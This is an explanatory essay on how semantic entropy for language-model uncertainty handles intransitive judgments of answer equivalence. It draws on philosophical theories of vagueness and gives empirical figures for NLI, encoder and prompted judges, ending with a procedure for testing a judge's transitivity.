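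These rules separate two kinds of intransitivity that would look the same in a list of verdicts. The durations A, B and C fit a semiorder with a threshold of ten minutes, but "France", "Paris", "Lyon" and "Marseille" don't fit one under the relaxed rule. If no two of the cities match, the outermost two must be more than two thresholds apart on any scale, so "France" can't be within one threshold of both. This failure comes from comparing answers with different amounts of detail, and a theory of vagueness doesn't help with that.

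### Fara's challenge

Most philosophers since Goodman have assumed that matching is intransitive. Graff, who later published as Delia Graff Fara, argued that "looks the same as" is transitive, first in her thesis and then in *Phenomenal continua and the sorites* (2001).

Her main reason is that if two patches look the same and one looks red, then surely the other looks red too. Denying this truism would seem confused, not just mistaken. But if a chain of patches leads from red to orange, and each looks the same as the next, the truism implies that the orange patch looks red. Graff would rather deny that such a chain exists than reject the truism.

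Graff also argued that the usual evidence against the transitivity of "looks the same as" is weak. An observer who looks at patches 14 and 15 and then at patches 15 and 16 sees patch 15 twice, and it may look different each time. Graff compares drawing a conclusion from these observations with concluding that "taller than" is intransitive because Michael was taller than Graham in 1990, Graham taller than Dan in 1985, and Dan taller than Michael in 1995.

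Graff argues that seeing everything at once doesn't make intransitive matching possible either. She gives Dummett's observer three translucent clock hands, red at twelve o'clock, yellow at two and blue at four. The yellow hand should look to be in the same place as the red, making orange, and also in the same place as the blue, making green. But the red and blue hands look to be in different places, so the yellow hand would have to look to be in two places at once. Graff concludes that no such observer could exist. Since we are supposed to differ from that observer only in degree, our own matching can't be intransitive either.

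Chuard and Corry, in *Looks Non-transitive!*, reply that the truism doesn't exclude intransitivity. Three neighboring patches may all look red and still form an intransitive triple, since "red" covers many shades. A chain conflicts with the truism only if it runs from patches that look red to patches that don't, and shorter stretches of such a chain might still be intransitive. Chuard and Corry admit that the reply may not work for exact descriptions, such as "looks exactly the color that patch 1 looks". De Clercq and Horsten (2004), in *Perceptual Indiscriminability*, defend Wright's proof of intransitivity, which starts from changes that look continuous. If each stage of such a change looks the same as the next, transitivity would make the first stage look the same as the last, and nobody would see any change. Graff answers that either no change really looks continuous or our powers of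 discrimination have no limit.

The dispute is still open, partly because it is unclear exactly which relation is in question, as *The phenomenal sorites and response dependence* points out. The point about separate comparisons applies to judges of meaning regardless of who is right about color. A judge that compares A with B and later B with C may read B differently each time, so intransitive judgments about the three don't by themselves show that the underlying relation is intransitive.

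### The nearest equivalence relations

If matching is intransitive and we still need groups, one option is to replace matching with an equivalence relation that resembles it as closely as possible. Timothy Williamson (1990) developed this idea for the character of experiences in *Logics of Phenomenal Character*, a chapter of his book *Identity and Discrimination*. He found that more than one relation meets the condition he derived for sameness of character.

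De Clercq and Horsten (2005), in *Closer*, describe his method in general terms and list meanings, with sentences as the things compared, among the cases where it might apply. Williamson considered two directions of approach:

- From above, find the smallest equivalence relation that keeps every match. It always exists and is unique, and it puts two items together whenever a chain of matches connects them.
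- From below, find an equivalence relation that adds no matches and that can't be made larger without adding one. There may be several.

Whether to approximate from below or from above depends on how matching relates to sameness of meaning. If matching is necessary for sameness but not sufficient, some matching pairs differ in meaning, and we should approximate from below. If it is sufficient but not necessary, some pairs with the same meaning don't match, and we should approximate from above. Kuhn and colleagues described their judge as slightly too lenient, which suggests approximating from below.

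Three answers can be partitioned in only five ways, so the whole construction fits in a table. Let A, B and C again be the three durations, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Groups | Changes to the matches | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| {A, B, C} | adds A–C | 0 |
| {A, B} and {C} | drops B–C | 0.50 |
| {A} and {B, C} | drops A–B | 0.69 |
| {A}, {B} and {C} | drops A–B and B–C | 1.03 |
| {A, C} and {B} | adds A–C, drops A–B and B–C | 0.61 |

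The approximation from above is the single group. It repeats the sorites argument, since it groups together the two ends of any chain of small steps. De Clercq and Horsten note that on this approach there would be only one perceived color, so orange and yellow would be the same. LM-Polygraph's grouping by chains of matches is also an approximation from above.

The two approximations from below are {A, B} with {C} and {A} with {B, C}. Putting all three answers in separate groups also adds no matches, but it drops more matches than necessary, because either A–B or B–C could be restored. The matches give no reason to prefer either approximation. Williamson considered preferring the one with the fewest groups, but here both have two. The preference would help with a chain of four answers, where it would favor two pairs over a middle pair with a single answer on each side, which makes three groups.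 But Williamson did not recommend it as a general rule.

De Clercq and Horsten propose allowing both additions and removals of matches and counting each as one mistake. They give an example with five items, *a* to *e*, in which the matches are *ac*, *ad*, *bc*, *bd*, *cd* and *ed*. Grouping all five items together adds four matches. The approximation from below that they consider groups *b*, *c* and *d*, leaves *a* and *e* alone, and drops three matches. Grouping *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* and leaving *e* alone adds one match and drops one, for two mistakes. If the items were five equally frequent answers, the corresponding entropies would be 0, 0.95 and 0.50, so the choice of approximation greatly affects the entropy. However, counting mistakes doesn't help with A, B and C, because three groupings of any intransitive triple tie at one mistake each.

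Ties between groupings become rare if each pair of answers gets a degree of confidence instead of a yes or no. But De Clercq and Horsten point out that even a single best approximation might not be the correct criterion. Having slightly fewer mistakes than the alternatives is a reason to choose a grouping, but only weak evidence that it separates the answers where their meanings really differ.

When several approximations remain, Williamson reportedly hesitated between two views. One is that exactly one approximation is correct, though we may never know which, and the other is that there is no fact about which is correct. These views correspond to two theories of vagueness, epistemicism and supervaluationism respectively. Philosophers developed both theories, and their rivals, for words like "heap" and "bald". The consequences for semantic entropy below, including all the entropy values,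 are inferences from the theories, and the philosophers did not draw them.

### Epistemicism

Epistemicists hold that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can locate. On this view, some particular grain turns a non-heap into a heap, so one of the premises in the sorites argument is false. In the outage example, perhaps S83 means the same as S60 and S84 doesn't.

Williamson, who defended this view in later work, explains our ignorance by a margin for error. When knowledge is inexact, we can know that a case falls on one side of a boundary only if very similar cases fall on that side as well. Close to the boundary, some very similar cases fall on the other side, so anyone who classifies S83 correctly does so by luck.

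The usual objection is that nothing could put the boundary in one exact place. Williamson answers that the way people use a word fixes its boundary, though nobody can calculate the boundary from the use. Diana Raffman objects that this makes the boundary unknowable, along with the pattern of use and the function that connects the two. Williamson replies that no theory lets us calculate meanings from facts about use, so the problem is not specific to his.

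A related worry is that usage could be perfectly balanced, with speakers equally unwilling to say that a man is thin and that he isn't. Williamson answers that falsity is just the absence of truth, so in a tie "he is thin" is false. For paraphrases, the same rule would make a perfectly balanced pair differ in meaning if we start from "means the same as", but synonymous if we start from "differs in meaning from". The answer therefore needs a reason to treat one of these phrases as basic.

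If epistemicism is right about sameness of meaning, and the relation is identity of meaning, then there is one true partition and one true entropy. The second condition is needed because a sharp boundary doesn't guarantee transitivity. For example, "within ten minutes of" has a sharp boundary but isn't transitive.

Suppose we know only that A and C differ in meaning. The true entropy is then 0.50, 0.69 or 1.03, depending on whether B belongs with A, with C or with neither. More samples would improve the estimates of the three probabilities but wouldn't reveal where B belongs. An epistemicist can still assign probabilities to the three groupings and average their entropies. With equal probabilities the average is 0.74, which is a reasonable best guess if, as epistemicists hold, one of the groupings is correct.

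### Supervaluationism

Supervaluationists, such as Kit Fine and Rosanna Keefe, think usage leaves the boundary undecided. A vague word can be made precise in many admissible ways, all of which respect the clear cases. A sentence is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither.

On this view, the general claim that one more grain never makes a heap is false, because every way of making "heap" precise has a cutoff. But no single instance of the claim is false, because different ways of making "heap" precise put the cutoff at different numbers. So it is true that some number of grains is the boundary, even though no particular number can truly be called the boundary.

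Critics find that hard to accept, because a claim that something exists normally requires an example. Supervaluationists reply that a sharp boundary would require some particular number to be the cutoff on every version, and they deny that there is such a number. Keefe grants that the result is counterintuitive but defends it by arguing that the theory as a whole does better than its rivals.

Applied to meanings, the theory gives a set of admissible groupings, and so a range of entropies. Every admissible grouping must be a real partition, because "means the same" requires transitivity, and must keep A and C apart. If B may go with A, with C or with neither, the entropy ranges from 0.50 to 1.03. If only Williamson's approximations from below are admissible, it ranges from 0.50 to 0.69. In both cases "the entropy is above 0.4" is true and "the entropy is above 0.6" is neither true nor false.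 Averaging these entropies makes less sense than it does for an epistemicist, because there is no hidden value to estimate.

Fixed bins can easily produce the admissible partitions. With 20-minute bins, A and B share a bin if the bins start at 55 minutes, and B and C share one if they start at 45. Both sets of bins are transitive and perfectly repeatable, and neither is better justified.

The entropy can be definite even when the grouping of answers is not. If A, B and C are equally likely, both of Williamson's approximations have entropy 0.637, so it is true that the entropy is 0.637, although there is no fact about which two answers belong together.

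It would be a mistake to merge only the answers that belong together on every admissible partition. No two of the three answers share a group under both of Williamson's approximations, so this rule would keep all three apart. With probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the resulting entropy is 1.03, higher than that of either partition. It is safer to calculate the entropy for each partition and then look at what the results have in common.

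The range has its own borderline cases, because "admissible" is vague too. For example, it may be unclear whether a partition that separates "about 60 minutes" from "about 63 minutes" is admissible. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness. Williamson used it to argue that truth on all admissible versions can't be what we mean by truth, but Keefe disputes this. Higher-order vagueness also makes the endpoints of an entropy range less exact than they look.

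### Degrees of sameness

Degree theorists hold that a sentence can be partly true. Suppose S60 means the same as itself to degree 1, and each added minute lowers the degree by 1/60, reaching 0 at S120. In Jan Łukasiewicz's logic, an "if" sentence falls short of full truth only by as much as its second half is less true than its first. Each conditional premise is then true to degree 59/60, or about 0.98. All the premises are true or very nearly true, but the small losses add up to a completely false conclusion.

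The weak point of degree theories is their use of exact numbers. It is hard to see what makes a sentence true to degree 0.98 rather than 0.97, and some comparisons have no obvious order. For example, two reddish patches may differ in hue and brightness so that neither is redder than the other. Nicholas Smith responds with a version that allows many acceptable interpretations of a vague word, so no single assignment of numbers has to be right.

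Graded transitivity, as in the logic of approximate entailment, combines the degree to which A matches B with the degree to which B matches C, and requires A to match C to at least the resulting degree. The strength of this requirement depends on the operation that combines the degrees. The table shows the lowest degree to which the two ends of a chain can match when every neighboring pair matches to degree 0.9.

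| Operation for "both" | After 2 steps | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller of the two degrees | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Product | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| Łukasiewicz (sum minus 1, but at least 0) | 0.80 | 0 |

If similarity falls by 0.01 per minute, A and B are similar to degree 0.9, as are B and C, but A and C only to degree 0.8. Łukasiewicz's form of transitivity holds, but the product form fails because 0.8 is less than 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If similarity instead falls by a tenth of its value every ten minutes, A and C are similar to degree 0.81, and the Łukasiewicz and product forms both hold. The smaller-of-two form fails in both cases.

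Only the smaller-of-two form guarantees non-overlapping groups at every cutoff. If the degree for A and B reaches a given cutoff, and so does the degree for B and C, then the degree for A and C must reach it too. The entropy is therefore well defined once we choose how strict the cutoff should be, and raising the cutoff splits groups without rearranging them. Suppose A and B have degree 0.9, and C has degree 0.4 with each of them. A cutoff of 0.3 gives one group and an entropy of 0, a cutoff of 0.6 groups A with B and gives 0.50, and a cutoff of 0.95 separates all three and gives 1.03.

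This form also brings back the paradox. If every sentence in the outage chain matches the next to degree 0.98, then S60 and S120 must also match to degree 0.98. A chain along which sameness declines gradually needs one of the weaker forms, and these don't guarantee a partition at any given cutoff. Someone who accepts graded sameness for such chains therefore has a reason to measure uncertainty directly from the degrees, without forming groups.

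### Contextualism

Contextualists hold that the boundary of a vague word shifts with the context in which people use it. On Graff's account, if two things are relevantly similar in a context, the word applies to both or neither. Her later work ties this similarity to a speaker's interests. Someone choosing a cherry tree for the yard has little to gain from distinguishing two trees of nearly the same height, and even less while looking at both. The trees count as the same for present purposes, so if one is tall, the other is too.

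This explains why each step of the sorites argument looks true. When we consider a pair, we move the word's boundary so that it doesn't fall between the two. But no single context makes all the steps true together, and the argument works only if the word keeps the same meaning throughout.

Jason Stanley objected that the paradox survives in sentences where the meaning apparently can't shift. In "if that is a heap then that is too, and if that is, then that is", the later clauses leave out "a heap", and we fill it in from the first. In "Jack is tired now and Jill is too", "now" must refer to the same time for both people, so if "heap" depends on context in the way "now" does, its meaning shouldn't change between clauses either. Raffman, who defends contextualism, denies that vague words work like "now". In "that elephant is big, and so is that flea", the standard for "big" changes between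 the elephant and the flea.

Applied to answers, contextualism gives one partition and one entropy for each context. Fixing the question is not enough to fix the context, because the boundary can move even when the question and the purpose stay the same. A judge that compares ten answers in 45 separate calls may be working in 45 contexts. Its verdicts can then form an intransitive triple even if each one is correct, as with a judge that switches between questions. The mistake would be to combine the three verdicts as if they shared a context.

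Showing the judge all three answers at once fixes the context but may not produce a confident judgment. If A is relevantly similar to B, and B to C, but A clearly differs from C, no standard can group each similar pair together and still separate A from C. Graff thinks this conflict explains why people hesitate in the middle of a sorites series. Telling the judge to sort the three answers would force a partition, but the judge might have no good reason for the one it chose.

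Raffman's later theory drops the dependence on context and gives a vague word many equally permissible stopping places. Going down from age 90 to age 50, competent speakers have to stop calling people "old" somewhere, but where they stop is arbitrary. Two people who put B in different groups would then both be correct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most prominent criticism is that this makes truth far too relative, since truth varies even after every feature of the context is fixed.

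### Strict and tolerant truth

Each of these theories gives up the tolerance principle in its plain form. *Tolerant, Classical, Strict* (Pablo Cobreros, Paul Égré, David Ripley and Robert van Rooij, 2012) keeps it and changes what counts as a valid argument. The paper starts with an ordinary sharp line between the things a word applies to and the things it doesn't, and a relation of similarity that need not be transitive. A word applies strictly to a thing if everything similar to that thing falls on the "applies" side of the line, and tolerantly if at least one thing similar to it does.

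Take four answers, "about 60", "about 70", "about 80" and "about 90 minutes", each similar only to itself and its neighbors. Suppose the sharp line falls between 70 and 80.

| Answer | Same as "about 60" by the line | Strictly the same | Tolerantly the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 60 | yes | yes | yes |
| about 70 | yes | no | yes |
| about 80 | no | no | yes |
| about 90 | no | no | no |

On this approach, an argument is valid if its conclusion is at least tolerantly true whenever its premises are strictly true. A step from one answer to a similar one is therefore valid, as tolerance requires. But its conclusion may be only tolerantly true, in which case it can't be used as a strictly true premise for the next step. In the table, the arguments from "about 60" to "about 70" and to "about 80" are valid, but adding a third step makes the argument invalid. The sorites argument is invalid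 because it combines too many steps, although each step is valid on its own.

Giving up the chaining of inferences doesn't affect arguments that don't mention similarity, so mathematicians can still use one result to prove another. Cobreros and colleagues show that, among these arguments, exactly the classically valid ones remain valid, so chaining fails only when the reasoning relies on tolerance.

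Tolerant sameness doesn't give the probabilities needed to compute an entropy. The first three answers are tolerantly the same as "about 60", and the last three are tolerantly the same as "about 90". If the four answers are equally likely, each group has probability 0.75, so the probabilities add up to 1.5 instead of 1. Strict sameness leaves half the probability outside both groups, because "about 70" and "about 80" are not strictly the same as either "about 60" or "about 90". Grouping by the sharp line gives an entropy of 0.69, but similarity alone doesn't determine where that line should go.

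The theory limits how far a grouping program should rely on a chain of matches. In the 2023 algorithm, two members of a group are at most two matches apart, since both match the representative. If the starting point holds strictly, the members are at least tolerantly the same. LM-Polygraph joins answers through chains of any length, so two answers in the same group may not be even tolerantly the same.

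## Choosing a judge of equivalence and testing whether it is transitive

A judge applies the chosen definition of sameness to pairs of answers. Even a perfect judge will find some intransitive triples, because the definition allows them, as with "1998" and the two full dates. A judge's mistakes can add other intransitive triples or remove some. A judge that matches every answer with every other, for example, is transitive but useless, because it can't tell different meanings apart. Accuracy and transitivity therefore need separate tests.

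### Three kinds of judge

An NLI classifier takes a pair of texts in one order and assigns a probability to each of its three labels, so testing for entailment in both directions takes two runs. Kuhn and colleagues used a classifier so much smaller than the main model that a comparison took less time than generating one token of an answer.

A prompted language model reads the question, both answers and an instruction, and writes a verdict. The instruction can describe the exact relation that matters, whereas an NLI classifier can only apply the labels it learned in training. However, each comparison takes more compute because it is a separate call to a larger model. If the model samples its output, the same pair can get different verdicts on different runs.

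The judge that needs the least compute is an encoder, which turns each answer separately into a vector (a long list of numbers). Two answers count as equivalent if the cosine of the angle between their vectors exceeds a cutoff. This verdict is always symmetric, but because the encoder compresses each answer before the comparison, it can lose details that the comparison depends on.

| Judge | Work needed to compare ten answers with one another |
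|---|---|
| NLI classifier | 90 runs, two for each of the 45 pairs |
| Prompted language model | 45 calls to ask about equivalence, or 90 to ask about entailment in each direction |
| Encoder | 10 runs, then 45 quick calculations |

The difference in running time grows with the number of answers. With 20 answers per question, Hoche and colleagues measured 1.1 to 1.2 seconds for the NLI comparisons, compared with 0.03 to 0.04 seconds with an encoder.

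### Agreement with people, and among people

Kuhn and colleagues checked their NLI judge by hand-labeling 300 samples from TriviaQA and 300 from CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage. The judge's labels matched theirs on 92.7% of the TriviaQA samples and about 95% of the CoQA samples (95.5% in the main text, 95.3% in the appendix). With 300 samples, the TriviaQA figure has a sampling error of about three percentage points either way.

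The judge was less accurate when the answering model's temperature, which controls how often it picks unlikely tokens, was set to 1.5. Kuhn and colleagues inspected 100 of the judge's verdicts at this temperature and found that only 61% were correct. Many of the answers were nonsensical strings of words from the passage, so it's hard to say what they mean, let alone whether two of them mean the same thing. A judge's accuracy therefore depends on the answers it is judging, and we can't assume it will be the same for another model or setting.

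A single accuracy figure also does not distinguish between splitting answers that mean the same and merging answers that don't. If 90% of the pairs in a test match, a judge that labels every pair "same" is 90% accurate. Wrong splits raise the entropy and wrong merges lower it, so anyone relying on the score needs to know both error rates.

The remaining 7.3% of TriviaQA verdicts are mistakes only if the hand labels are right, and people often disagree about entailment. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019) that many disagreements persist when researchers collect more ratings or give raters more context, so carelessness can't explain them all. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 labels for each of 4,645 inference examples. The models they tested were almost perfect on examples where people agreed, but barely better than guessing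 where people disagreed. Neither study compared answers to the same question, but both suggest that apparent errors are concentrated in pairs without one clearly correct label.

Plain paraphrases are much easier to judge. In *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions* (Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein, 2024), two annotators checked 100 machine-written rewordings and marked 99% as equivalent to the originals. Those rewordings had already passed an NLI filter, so they were easy cases.

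Even modest disagreement between people limits how precisely a judge's accuracy can be measured. If two careful people disagree on 5% of pairs, and a judge disagrees with one of them on 7.3%, it could disagree with the other on anywhere from 2.3% to 12.3%.

Taking a majority vote doesn't settle the matter, because it can create an intransitive triple out of perfectly consistent opinions. Suppose three people sort answers A, B and C, which have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2:

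| Person | Groups | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {A, B, C} | 0 |
| 2 | {A, B} and {C} | 0.50 |
| 3 | {A} and {B, C} | 0.69 |

Two of the three people match A with B, and two match B with C, but only one matches A with C. A judge that reproduced the majority labels perfectly would fail a transitivity test, even though each person's own labels pass it. It's better to keep each person's grouping, compute an entropy for each, and report the spread.

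### Where each judge goes wrong

Hoche and colleagues tested what affects the verdicts of off-the-shelf judges by building sets of answer pairs that each isolate one difference. For the NLI test, they took the shortest and longest correct answers to each of 1,000 questions. One pair consists of "Charles Darwin." and a full sentence that also gives the year *The Origin of Species* appeared. The average entailment probability over both directions was the 0.29 mentioned earlier.

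Strict entailment explains part of that low score, since the bare name doesn't entail the year. But the average was even lower, 0.27, for full-sentence answers paired with bare reference answers, such as "The capital of France is Paris." and "Paris". A reader who knows the question would call these two equivalent, because the sentence adds nothing to the name.

Encoders tend to make the opposite mistake. Hoche and colleagues had a language model change only the key fact in a correct answer, for instance by replacing Charles Darwin with Alfred Wallace. An ordinary sentence encoder gave these contradictory pairs an average similarity of 0.91, because they share a topic and nearly all their words. It gave only 0.36 to the equivalent pairs of a sentence and a bare name. No cutoff can separate the two kinds of pair, since a typical contradictory pair scores far above a typical equivalent one.

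Some methods take vectors from inside the model that wrote the answers instead of using a separate encoder. These vectors depend too much on how an answer ends. For 491 questions, Hoche and colleagues found a right and a wrong answer with the same last four words, such as one sentence naming Heath Ledger and another naming Jack Nicholson as the actor who "played the role in the film". The vectors for the two answers in each pair had an average similarity of 0.87.

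Their replacement is the comparison trained on right and wrong answers. It starts from the same sentence encoder and takes the question together with each answer as input. Training pushes the similarity between two correct answers above the similarity between a correct answer and a wrong one, by a margin of 0.2. They got usable examples from 1,720 questions.

| Pairs | Should match? | NLI | Ordinary encoder or internal vectors | Trained encoder |
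|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest and longest correct answers | yes | 0.29 | – | 0.80 |
| Full sentence and bare name | yes | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| Key fact changed | no | – | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Same last four words, different fact | no | – | 0.87 | 0.35 |

The trained encoder puts the averages in the right order, but 0.57 and 0.45 are both close to 0.5, the cutoff Hoche and colleagues used for grouping. Many pairs must fall on the wrong side of that cutoff unless individual scores stay very near their averages.

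The new encoder still improved error detection in 120 of 126 comparisons across seven uncertainty measures and 18 combinations of models and datasets. The best mean AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.76. The gain depended on the wrong answers in the training data. Training on matching pairs alone gave an AUROC of 0.650, worse than the untrained encoder's 0.679. Adding answers to unrelated questions as mismatches gave 0.705, and using wrong answers to the same question gave 0.759.

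Changing the judge raised semantic entropy's AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.577 to 0.840. On WebQuestions, another question set, the NLI version scored 0.488, slightly worse than guessing. Kuhn and colleagues had reported 0.83 on TriviaQA with an NLI judge, but they prompted their model with examples of very short answers. Hoche and colleagues did not restrict answer length, so an entailment test could split answers over extra detail much more often. The two papers also used different models, so length may not explain the whole gap.

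The trained encoder can still produce intransitive triples, as can any similarity score with a cutoff. At a cutoff of 0.5, A and C are certain to match if A–B and B–C both score above 0.87. The short and long correct answers average only 0.80, so even answers that agree on the fact can form an intransitive triple. The cutoff also affects error detection. For discrete semantic entropy, the mean AUROC rose steadily from 0.656 at a cutoff of 0.3 to 0.751 at 0.7, the highest cutoff tested.

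### Code: a definite relation to measure against

Computer programs are unusually well suited to testing a judge, because any intransitive triple must be the judge's error. Two programs are functionally equivalent if they produce the same outputs for all valid inputs. This relation depends only on each program's input-output behavior, which is definite, so it is transitive and has no borderline cases like those "about 60 minutes" creates. No procedure can decide functional equivalence for all programs (Rice's theorem), but running two programs on the same tests gives good evidence.

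In *Functional Entropy*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) had five language models write solutions to 1,711 programming problems. For each problem they took one answer generated without random sampling and ten sampled answers. They grouped the answers twice, once with a DeBERTa classifier and once with Gemini-2.5-Flash, prompted to classify two programs as functionally equivalent or not. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the five models for predicting whether a program is correct.

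| Language | Problems | Entropy with NLI judge | Entropy with prompted judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 1,055 | 0.50–0.53, and 0.74 for one model | 0.83–0.86 |
| Java | 386 | 0.48–0.56 | 0.63–0.70 |
| SQL (database queries) | 270 | 0.47–0.58 | 0.67–0.84 |

The NLI judge failed because it put nearly all the programs for a problem into one group, even when they behaved differently. The same kind of classifier separates equivalent prose answers when one has extra words. The judge would still score very well on a transitivity test, because a single group contains no intransitive triples.

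The classifier's probabilities were more useful than its labels. A score that averages the probability it assigns to there being no contradiction reached 0.70 to 0.71 on Python and 0.67 to 0.79 on SQL. Bouchard and colleagues suggest that the classifier handles SQL better because SQL queries look more like English.

They also checked the prompted judge by running the programs. When it called two programs equivalent, it was right 93% to 97% of the time (its precision). It was much worse at recognizing equivalent programs, wrongly separating 10.3% to 17.9% of the Python answers from others that behaved the same. For SQL, the upper bounds on this error rate were 42.4% to 45.1%.

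Bouchard and colleagues call these wrong splits conservative because they make a model look more uncertain than it is. That is reasonable if the main worry is trusting bad code, but the score then overstates the entropy of the true partition, even though it ranks programs well. Replacing Gemini-2.5-Flash as the judge with the smaller Flash-Lite changed the AUROC by no more than 0.02, while using GPT-4o-mini lowered it by up to 0.07. The judges may still have grouped programs differently, since different groupings can rank the problems almost equally well.

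### Checking a judge against itself

Execution isn't available for ordinary prose, and hand labels are expensive. Consistency tests need neither, because they compare a judge's verdicts with one another.

Arakelyan and colleagues tested six NLI classifiers this way. For each classifier, they took premise-hypothesis pairs it had labeled correctly and had a language model write ten rewordings of each hypothesis. They kept only the rewordings that the classifier judged equivalent to the original in both directions, then substituted each one for the original and reran the classifier. On MNLI, the dataset used to train the classifiers, at least one rewording changed the label for 12.9% of the pairs on average. On two other datasets the figure was 23.7%.

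These figures count a pair as a failure if any of ten rewordings changes the label, so they are not drops in accuracy, and the failure rate for a single rewording is lower. Among MNLI pairs whose correct label is entailment, 13.4% failed. The rate per rewording would be 1.3% if only one of the ten changed the label in each failed pair, and 13.4% only if all ten did. Most of the new labels were "neutral", and only 2.8% of pairs changed to contradiction.

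Each failure of this kind breaks transitivity. The classifier labels the premise as entailing the hypothesis, and the hypothesis and its rewording as entailing each other, but it does not label the premise as entailing the rewording. Its confidence was also lower on the rewordings that changed a label, which suggests that the failures are concentrated in borderline cases.

Other labels besides entailment must also be consistent across three texts. Wu and Last (2025), in *Transitive self-consistency evaluation of NLI models without gold labels*, tested whether four classifiers follow four consistency rules. They took premise-hypothesis pairs from existing datasets and made a third text by replacing one word of the hypothesis with its antonym. They kept the cases where a classifier labeled the relation between the hypothesis and the altered version as entailment in both directions or contradiction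 in both directions. In the table, A is the premise, B the hypothesis and C the altered hypothesis, and the ranges cover the four classifiers.

| A to B | B to C | Violation: A to C is | MNLI | SNLI | WANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| entailment | entailment | not entailment | 6–10% | 5–19% | 7–12% |
| entailment | contradiction | not contradiction | 26–35% | 15–29% | 12–17% |
| neutral | entailment | contradiction | 2–5% | 1–6% | 7–12% |
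| neutral | contradiction | entailment | 1–2% | 1–3% | 2–3% |

On ANLI, a dataset people wrote to fool classifiers, the rates for the top row ranged from 0% to 50%, but only 801 of the altered sentences came from ANLI, and few of those fit the rule.

The top row matters most for grouping answers. The rates in the row below it are much higher but less alarming than they look, because they include cases where A to C came out as neutral. A strict two-way test keeps A and C apart whether the label is neutral or contradiction. The relaxed rule treats the two labels differently, so a missed contradiction can make it count a pair as equivalent.

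A violation of transitivity proves that at least one verdict is wrong, but not which one. In one of Wu and Last's examples, a classifier correctly labeled a premise about the sun's heat as entailing "The human body is warmed by the sun". It then wrongly classified this sentence as equivalent to the same sentence about "the nonhuman body", and correctly labeled the premise neutral toward the altered version. Changing the last verdict to entailment would have restored transitivity but added a second error.

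All four classifiers labeled about 88% to 91% of the MNLI pairs correctly, yet they broke the entailment-contradiction rule on that dataset in more than a quarter of the cases where it applied, so accuracy was a poor guide to consistency. We can't use these rates to estimate how often sampled answers form intransitive triples. Antonym swaps are unusually tricky, and a premise often contains far more than its hypothesis, so most of these pairs would fail a two-way test.

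### From wrong pairs to intransitive triples

A small error rate on pairs can produce a large one on triples. Suppose that three answers mean the same, and that a judge wrongly splits each pair with probability 7.3%, independently of the others. The triple is intransitive if exactly one pair is split. (If two pairs are split, one answer simply stands apart from the other two, which is a consistent grouping.) The probability is

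$$3\times 0.073\times 0.927^2=0.188$$

so about 19% of such triples are intransitive. If the judge also wrongly merges 7.3% of the pairs that differ, the other kinds of triple fail less often:

| True meanings of the three answers | Main cause of intransitivity | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | one wrong split | 18.8% |
| Two the same, one different | one wrong merge | 12.6% |
| All different | two wrong merges | 1.5% |

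If ten answers all mean the same, a judge with this error rate gets all 45 comparisons right with probability 0.927⁴⁵, or about 3%. On average, it wrongly judges 3.3 pairs to differ in meaning, which makes 23 of the 120 triples intransitive. The 2023 algorithm makes only nine comparisons if the judge gets each one right, which happens about 51% of the time. In the other 49% of cases, it reports an entropy of at least 0.33 for a model that has no uncertainty about meaning.

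That result is opposite in direction to another known bias. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* finds that discrete semantic entropy is usually too low in small samples because some meanings never appear. Its experiments take the groups as given, but it acknowledges that wrongly splitting groups over minor differences in wording could raise the final estimate. An estimate that looks about right may therefore contain two errors that cancel.

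The independence assumption matters a great deal. Suppose five of the ten answers are short and five are long, and the judge matches answers only when they have similar lengths. It wrongly splits 25 of the 45 pairs (56%, far more than 7.3%), and the entropy comes out as 0.69 instead of 0. But its verdicts divide the answers into two groups, so no triple is intransitive.

Errors can also be concentrated in certain questions. If a judge splits every pair for 7.3% of the questions and none for the rest, its average error rate is the same as before, but 92.7% of the sets of ten pass all 45 comparisons instead of 3%. However the errors are distributed, the share of same-meaning triples that are intransitive can't exceed three times the error rate, or 21.9%, because each intransitive triple contains at least one wrong split. Independent errors already produce a share of 18.8%, so correlation can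 raise it only slightly, though it can lower it to zero.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because a single cause can affect many pairs at once. For example, Hoche and colleagues found that extra detail lowers NLI scores in general, and Bouchard and colleagues found a classifier that merged almost everything. A low count of intransitive triples is therefore weak evidence of accuracy, but a high count is proof that something is wrong with the judge, the rule or the assumption that the answers have separate meanings.

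### A test for a particular judge

Since published figures carry over so poorly, anyone who relies on semantic entropy should test the judge on their own answers. One way to do it is as follows:

1. Sample ten answers to each of a few hundred questions, using the same model, prompts and temperature as the finished system.
2. Judge all 45 pairs for each question in both directions, and save the scores as well as the verdicts. With a prompted judge that decides equivalence directly, present each pair in both orders.
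3. Repeat the run. A classifier gives the same result for the same input, so change something harmless, such as a final period.
4. Count the triples in which exactly two of the three pairs match. Divide by the number of triples with at least two matches, since the others can't fail.
5. Read a sample of the failures and find the cause of each.
6. Have at least two people label a random sample of pairs, and count wrong splits and wrong merges separately.

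Reporting how many questions contain any failure also helps, because triples overlap. If every pair among ten answers matches except one, that pair's verdict makes eight triples intransitive. Questions are closer to independent than triples, so they're the better unit for statistics. If 300 randomly chosen questions contain no failures, the true share of questions with a failure is probably below 1%.

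Repeating the run separates random mistakes from stable ones. If errors are independent from run to run, taking the majority of three verdicts reduces the rate of wrong splits from 7.3% to 1.5% and the share of intransitive same-meaning triples from 19% to about 4%. Repetition does not correct mistakes that the judge makes every time.

The remedy depends on what the failures look like:

| Finding | Example | Remedy |
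|---|---|---|
| The verdict changes between runs | any pair near the cutoff | Combine repeated verdicts |
| The judge makes the same mistake every time | "human body" matched with "nonhuman body" | Replace or retrain the judge |
| The answers differ in detail | "Paris", "France" and "Lyon" under the relaxed rule | Change the rule |
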